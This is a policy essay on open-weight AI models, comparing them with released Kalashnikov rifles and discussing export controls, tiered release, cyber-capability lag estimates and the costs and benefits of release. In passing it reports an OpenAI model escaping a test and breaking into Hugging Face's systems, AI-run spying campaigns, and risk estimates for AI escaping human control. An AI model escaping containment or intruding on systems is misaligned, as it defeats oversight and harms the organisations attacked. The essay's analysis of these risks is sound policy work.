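In a piece published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei argues that forbidding American businesses to use Kimi K3 would mostly protect American AI companies from competition, because someone planning a cyberattack or a biological attack is unlikely to be a legitimate American business. He argues that a ban also wouldn't prevent a Chinese military lead, his main fear, because the most dangerous model might be one that a laboratory trains in secret and gives only to the army.

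This argument is persuasive about misuse. A ban might still reduce other risks, such as hidden flaws in models that American companies build into their products, but a security review of those products would be a narrower remedy. MacCarthy, who also opposes a ban, argues that ordinary use of any AI model carries foreseeable risks, so open models should have to meet the same risk-reduction requirements as closed ones.

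US government policy remained unsettled. In 2024 the NTIA recommended collecting evidence about open models, comparing it with set thresholds and restricting models only if the evidence justified it. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a framework for testing frontier models before release, but the reviews were voluntary and exempted open-weight models. Officials told AI companies on 4 August that they were considering ending the exemption, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

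### China's choice

The Chinese government could have stopped the release of Kimi K3. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July. The next day, at a conference in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", and ten days later Moonshot published the weights.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading Xi's remark as a decision to keep models open whatever the risk. In the same speech, Xi called for "security and controllability" and for better protection against loss of control. The phrase about openness dates from a 2017 government plan, before large language models existed. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

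Publishing model weights has served China well so far. It has put Chinese technology into products around the world, helped start-ups attract money and staff, and undercut the high prices of American companies. Because American controls limit China's supply of chips, a Chinese laboratory may struggle to serve many customers while training its next model. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve some of those customers. Tighter American controls on chips may therefore encourage Chinese companies to publish more.

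Webster doubts that open models will help dissidents, though people who expect a crackdown often suppose they will. Anyone trying to reach a large Chinese audience still has to use platforms that check identities and monitor posts, and the developers build some political discipline into the weights. The best models are also expensive to run at full capacity.

He thinks a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to change Beijing's mind. That hadn't happened by August, and the US and British governments judged in a joint assessment that recent Chinese models were well behind in offensive cyber abilities. If those abilities improve, Beijing's view could change quickly, because people who want to attack China can also download openly released Chinese models.

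Like the Soviet government in 1955, the Chinese government can still withhold the technology and has political reasons to share it. But it can control only whether a company publishes its model weights, not who downloads them, so the United States gets them at the same time as countries friendly to China.

### Controls before release

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights when they publish them but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that such controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as equipment with serial numbers that inspectors can track. The Fable case shows that this view is slightly too narrow, because a hosted model has a chokepoint in the developer's servers, even though officials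 used that chokepoint badly.

A control can cover every copy of a model's weights only before they are openly released. Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which a model's assessed risk determines how open it should be. A low-risk model could go to everyone, while a riskier one might go only to vetted researchers or be offered only through a hosted service. This is more sensible than treating all open models alike, since most are harmless.

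Tiered release has two practical weaknesses. A middle tier needs effective security, as the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model showed. The assessment also has to measure what a model can do without its safeguards, because users can remove them after release. A regulator would learn very little from a test that only checked whether the model refused dangerous requests.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a product law, not an export control, but it covers foreign developers that supply the European market. Developers who publish their weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's design and use, are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

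The exemption does not cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American rule of 2025. Developers of these models, open or closed, must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. An open-weight developer can evaluate a model before publishing it. Afterwards, the developer may never hear about an incident, and there is little point in securing a file that anyone can download.

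No single government can test every model before release. Amodei wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, but he concedes the tests would have to be global and include China. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons, which threaten it too. Until it does, a strict American or European test would mainly bind developers who need access to those markets.

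### Controls after release

After a model's weights are released, governments can still regulate the companies that host the model or offer it for download. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls on models but argues that the firms providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse. A hosting company can close an account or watch for suspicious requests, and a download site can at least make a model harder to find.

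Computing power is the main remaining physical chokepoint, and the US government tightened its controls on it in November 2026. American rules already required a licence to export advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, but those companies could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence if they know that a foreign data centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now generally require licences too, because officials fear the chips will be diverted.

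Data centres that already served such Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the rule covers computing that companies could use to train or run advanced models. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos.

This rule resembles a traditional arms export control more than the Fable directive did, since it restricts hardware that somebody has to make, ship and install. It might slow the development of the next Kimi model, but it does little about the current one, which anyone with enough chips can already run. Enforcement depends on data centres finding out who really owns their customers.

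Commercial users are easier to control, since most large companies would obey a ban on a model. Restricting commercial use could protect those companies' customers, or favour domestic developers, without doing much to prevent deliberate attacks.

### Displacement and dependence

The usual objection to strict controls is that foreigners will buy elsewhere. The day after the Fable directive, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model under the permissive MIT licence and advertised access without borders, according to Lawfare. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen.

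Neither model can have been a response to the directive, because a model takes more than a day to build. Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks, and customers could use other American models in the meantime. The episode was good publicity for Z.ai, but it doesn't show how many customers left. Repeated shutdowns would increase the risk of losing customers, since a foreign company planning several years ahead would have reason to prefer downloaded weights that the US government can't switch off.

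Reinsch believes there is no good choice between weak and strict controls. Weak controls let rivals obtain dangerous technology, while strict ones reduce the revenue that pays for the next generation and encourage other countries to develop substitutes. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* favors judging models one at a time over a blanket control. That would at least spare small models, but officials would have to decide on each model before its developer published it.

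Restricting American open models would also leave countries that can't afford to train their own with either hosted American services, which can disappear overnight, or Chinese weights. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares China's approach to the way Huawei built telephone networks abroad. China gives the model away and gains money and influence by selling the products and services around it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* similarly argues that Europe would replace one dependence with another if it adopted Chinese models uncritically.

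Dependence on Qwen is weaker, however. A ministry that has downloaded the model and owns the hardware to run it can keep using that version whatever Beijing decides, just as the Beian factory could keep making rifles after China fell out with Moscow. It would still depend on China for better models, and perhaps for cloud services and technical help, whereas a ministry that relied on Fable 5 in June lost the model itself.

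## How long a released rifle or model stays useful and dangerous

The NATO-led force in Afghanistan captured AK-47s and AKMs made in the 1950s. According to Jenzen-Jones, the rifles were badly worn but still worked. A ministry that downloads Qwen today could also have a working copy in sixty years if it preserves the file, but it will probably want a newer model within a year or two.

### Old rifles

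A rifle has to withstand the heat and pressure of firing, so makers use steel or other tough alloys for the critical parts. The parts that wear out soonest, such as springs, are easy to replace. Years of firing without proper cleaning ruin an AK's barrel and eventually corrode the rifle's weak point, a thin metal tube. Before that, a neglected rifle mostly becomes less accurate.

Old rifles also stay useful because new ones aren't very different. Most armies still use the kinds of cartridge they began adopting after the Second World War, and India's factory in Korwa is making a modernised Kalashnikov in 2026. Even some of the German wartime rifles that preceded the AK turned up in the Syrian civil war, and their ammunition is still available.

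An army that replaces its rifles doesn't necessarily take the old ones out of circulation. In 2015 Croatia was switching to a rifle of its own and had 103,029 AK-type rifles in storage, over six times as many as it had in service. Since 1992 it had sold or given away 63,884 and decommissioned or destroyed only 5,899.

Rifles do go out of use, though. Jenzen-Jones cites an estimate that a quarter of all guns in civilian hands no longer work. Organised projects also destroyed at least 8.5 million small arms of all kinds between 1991 and 2006, about three-quarters of them from state armed services. That is roughly 400,000 military weapons a year, fewer than the 700,000 to 900,000 that the Small Arms Survey estimates are made annually.

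### Overtaken models

A model file does not wear out, and no government can collect and destroy every copy, but a model quickly falls behind as better ones appear. On Epoch AI's capability index, the largest Llama 2 model, from July 2023, scores 113, and Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 152. That gap is 39 points, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released more than eight months apart, differ by about eight. A rifle from the 1950s can still do most of what a new one does, but there is now little reason to choose Llama 2 for anything difficult.

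Old models may remain dangerous after they fall out of fashion, depending on what obstacles a user has to overcome to cause harm.

Some harms require beating a defence that keeps improving. A model that can find flaws in a web browser helps an attacker only until the browser's makers find and fix the same flaws. A model's relative capability, meaning its strength against current defences, usually declines after release because the model stays the same while the defences get better. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview alarmed security experts. Aspen Digital quotes the security-testing company XBOW as saying that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released that June, would have counted as the next Mythos if it had come out six months sooner.

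Other harms depend on a model's absolute capability, meaning whether it can help someone cross a fixed threshold, such as learning enough to make a dangerous pathogen. If a model can take an amateur over that threshold today, the same file can do so in ten years, no matter how many better models exist by then.

A Kalashnikov made in 1955 is less effective than it once was against soldiers with modern armour and night vision, but it is as dangerous as ever to an unarmed villager.

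Suppose, for illustration, that a hacking model and a pathogen model each initially cause 100 units of harm a year. If better defences halve the hacking model's yearly rate every six months, its total harm never exceeds about 72 units, however long copies survive. The pathogen model causes 1,000 units of harm in ten years if nothing reduces its rate.

Defences improve unevenly, so an old hacking model may be useless against a large bank but still work against a clinic that hasn't updated its software for years. The pathogen threshold can also move. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that stricter checks by companies that make DNA to order could remove most of the risk from amateurs. Those checks would not be enough once models could help invent new biological weapons. The threshold could also fall if scientists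 design more dangerous viruses and publish the details.

People may also get more out of an old model than they could when it was released. The consultancy Booz Allen argues in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that evaluations should cover the whole system, including the tools around the model and how much it may do without supervision. Those tools improve even when the weights don't. Running costs also tend to fall, and newer, smaller models catch up with older, larger ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year or less.

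The danger from an old open-weight model also depends on whether the model that surpasses it is open or closed. If a better open-weight model appears, the old one adds little danger because anyone with bad intentions can use the new one, but the world is no safer. A better closed model may have safeguards that block a harmful request the old model would fulfil, in which case the old model remains more useful for that purpose.

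### How far open models trail closed ones

The most detailed account of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability is the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. The institute (AISI) is a government body that has tested models for hacking ability since 2023. It compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

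AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest suited a data analyst with little knowledge of security, and the hardest normally required an expert with over ten years' experience. AISI also had each model attack simulated networks. Each model had ten attempts at the main network, which has about 20 machines and a chain of 32 steps. AISI thinks the chain would take a human expert about 20 hours.

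AISI then looked for the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between the two releases. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the simulated networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. These two gaps give the estimate of four to seven months. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

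The seven-month figure is less reliable because AISI had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also had no defenders. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

Researchers have measured the lag in several other ways. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and general ability. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability to place GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. For *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a general index from the company Artificial Analysis to find when a public closed model had first reached each open model's score.

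| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
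| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo, on 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

Some of the variation comes from the definition of catching up. Epoch AI counts an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model must score higher, Epoch AI's estimate of the lag rises from four months to six. The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the figure rose to 93 only because 29 more days had passed.

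The true lag is probably somewhat longer than most of these figures. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public ones. Closed laboratories also keep some of their best models unreleased, so outsiders cannot include them in the comparison. Even so, three to seven months is a short time for a government to act.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department considered Fable 5 dangerous enough to keep from every foreigner. By Raschka's measure, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5's score by early November, and on 1 December Amazon published an American open model that roughly matched it. This suggests that a control on a single closed model is useful for only a limited time, although the measure covers general ability and doesn't show that either open model can do the particular things that worried officials.

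A lag measured in months can understate the difference in what models can do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a test on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The best closed models turned an average of 20 of them into the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target, while Kimi K3 did so with none. On a 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, although it finished once in ten tries.

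The institutes switched off the closed models' outer safeguards for these tests, which is the right way to measure ability, but someone planning an attack can't get those versions. If the public versions refuse to help, the attacker's best option may be an open model six months behind.

### What the lead gives defenders

AISI calls the lag a preparation time, in which defenders who can use the best closed models look for weaknesses before similar open models arrive. Anthropic tried this on a large scale with Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public and gave to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The researchers work at Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that a restricted release was worthwhile, but 10,000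 vulnerabilities is still a large number.

The head start lasted about five months. GLM-5.3 came out in August, and Fasano and colleagues describe it as similarly capable and also able to build complete attacks on its own. Barry's figure suggests it is less capable. If the figure is measured back from the August release, GLM-5.3 would match the best closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

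Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until users have the fix. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied the period between the makers of the Firefox browser publishing a fix and users receiving it. They gave GLM-5.3 the published fixes, and it worked out the underlying flaws and built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. An attacker could have read the files and stolen the passwords of anyone who visited a malicious page with one of those versions.

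This was an experiment, and the attacks would not work on updated browsers. But it shows that a defender who uses the head start well can still be attacked when it ends, because attackers can learn where to look from a published fix. Software makers will need to get fixes to users much faster than they do now.

The same lead is much less useful in biology, where a defence takes years to develop. In the piece published by Anthropic, Amodei gives the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to produce Covid-19 vaccines. A six-month lead leaves enough time to repair a browser, but at most enough to begin work on a vaccine. A government that expects open models to reach a biological threshold has to start preparing well before any closed model reaches it.

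### Counting the harm

A rifle arms one person at a time and has one main use. Its victims can be counted, though the estimate of a quarter of a million deaths a year is rough. The number of copies of a model indicates very little about the amount of harm, because a hosting company can serve one copy to a million people, nearly all of them doing something harmless, while one person misuses another copy at home.

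It is also hard to connect a particular harm with a particular model. The victim of a break-in sees stolen data or a dead server, not the model that wrote the attack. A company with a closed model can search its own logs, which is how some cases come to light, but nobody has such logs for an open model on a private machine. The public record of misuse is therefore bound to be fuller for closed models, regardless of which kind is misused more.

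Booz Allen lists three serious incidents. In late 2025 Anthropic reported a large spying campaign that AI had carried out almost entirely by itself. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In August suspected Chinese attackers reportedly used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country. Booz Allen doesn't connect the spying campaign or the August attacks with an open model.

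In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, tries to check both sides' predictions. He recalls that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of it. Lambert thinks GLM-5.3, an open model, has reached Mythos Preview's level. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he saw little public evidence that much had changed, and he concluded that the world would have coped if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April.

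A few weeks later, Lambert was less sure. So many critical software flaws were disclosed in late October that people called it "Black October", and the Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to attacks were struggling to keep up. Lambert largely stands by his view, but he admits he is nervous about it and thinks "fine" was perhaps the wrong word. He now expects the software industry to go through a costly period of adjustment.

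His evidence is weak on both sides. A month is too short to judge, because attackers may need longer to plan and may hide their attacks. A rise in disclosed flaws can be good news, since many of the people finding them are defenders, and it doesn't show how many attacks succeeded or which models the attackers used.

The best-documented misuses of open models are less dramatic than the harms people have in mind when they compare a model to a weapon. People have made sexual images of others without their consent, and 10a Labs found hundreds of applications that a classifier judged malicious. Some of these harms have happened on a large scale.

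### The case for release and the case against

Open models have benefits that a rifle doesn't. According to AISI, users can keep their data to themselves, adapt a model to their own task, pay only for computing, and rely on a version that no company can change or withdraw. Some of AISI's safety research also requires access to weights. Even Amodei calls open models without dangerous abilities "a public good".

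Defenders can use open models as well. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because an extortion gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both are probably right about the organisations they have in mind, since Hugging Face has many AI engineers and most victims of cyberattacks don't.

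Greenblatt argues for tolerating releases even though he accepts that they would kill people. He estimates that open models that could substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average, mostly from a small chance of a catastrophe. Covid-19 killed about 30 million people, and he thinks such models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points.

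Those two numbers alone give only about 30,000 deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the added chance would have to be about a third of one per cent, or some of the pandemics would have to be much worse than Covid-19. Greenblatt allows for extreme outcomes and copycat attacks, and calls the estimate very uncertain. One commenter replied that terrorists have rarely tried to do as much damage as they could, which would suggest a lower figure.

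At $1 million to $10 million a death, 100,000 deaths a year would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion annually. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of publishing such a model are that large. He still thinks publication would probably do more good than harm, because outside researchers could study the model freely and the public would see what AI can do. Both might reduce the risk that AI systems escape human control, which he puts at about 30 per cent. But he wouldn't campaign for release, and he calls the deaths it could cause "a large tax in blood".

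The conclusion depends almost entirely on that 30 per cent and on how much the extra research would reduce it. A reader could accept all of Greenblatt's other figures and still conclude that nobody should publish such a model, either because they think an AI takeover is very unlikely or because they think companies might instead give safety researchers better access to closed models, as Greenblatt acknowledges.

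He also thinks releasing more capable models would probably be harmful once a model could speed up progress in AI methods by about half, or copy itself and keep running without human help. The ability to help invent new biological weapons would probably be another reason not to release a model.

Another commenter questioned whether safety research needs the largest open models. He said researchers had hardly used the full DeepSeek models and mostly worked with versions of 8 billion to 32 billion parameters, which will reach dangerous thresholds later than the largest models. Greenblatt replied that people do use models with 70 billion parameters and will probably use larger ones. If the commenter is mostly right, a developer could release its small models and hold back the largest, and researchers would lose little.

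Holding a model back is also easier to reverse than publishing it. If a model's main danger is hacking, a few months' delay lets defenders fix the flaws it can find, and the developer can then publish it with much less risk. For a model that can help someone make a pathogen, delay helps only if somebody uses the time to tighten checks on DNA orders or build other defences, because the model will be just as capable when it comes out.
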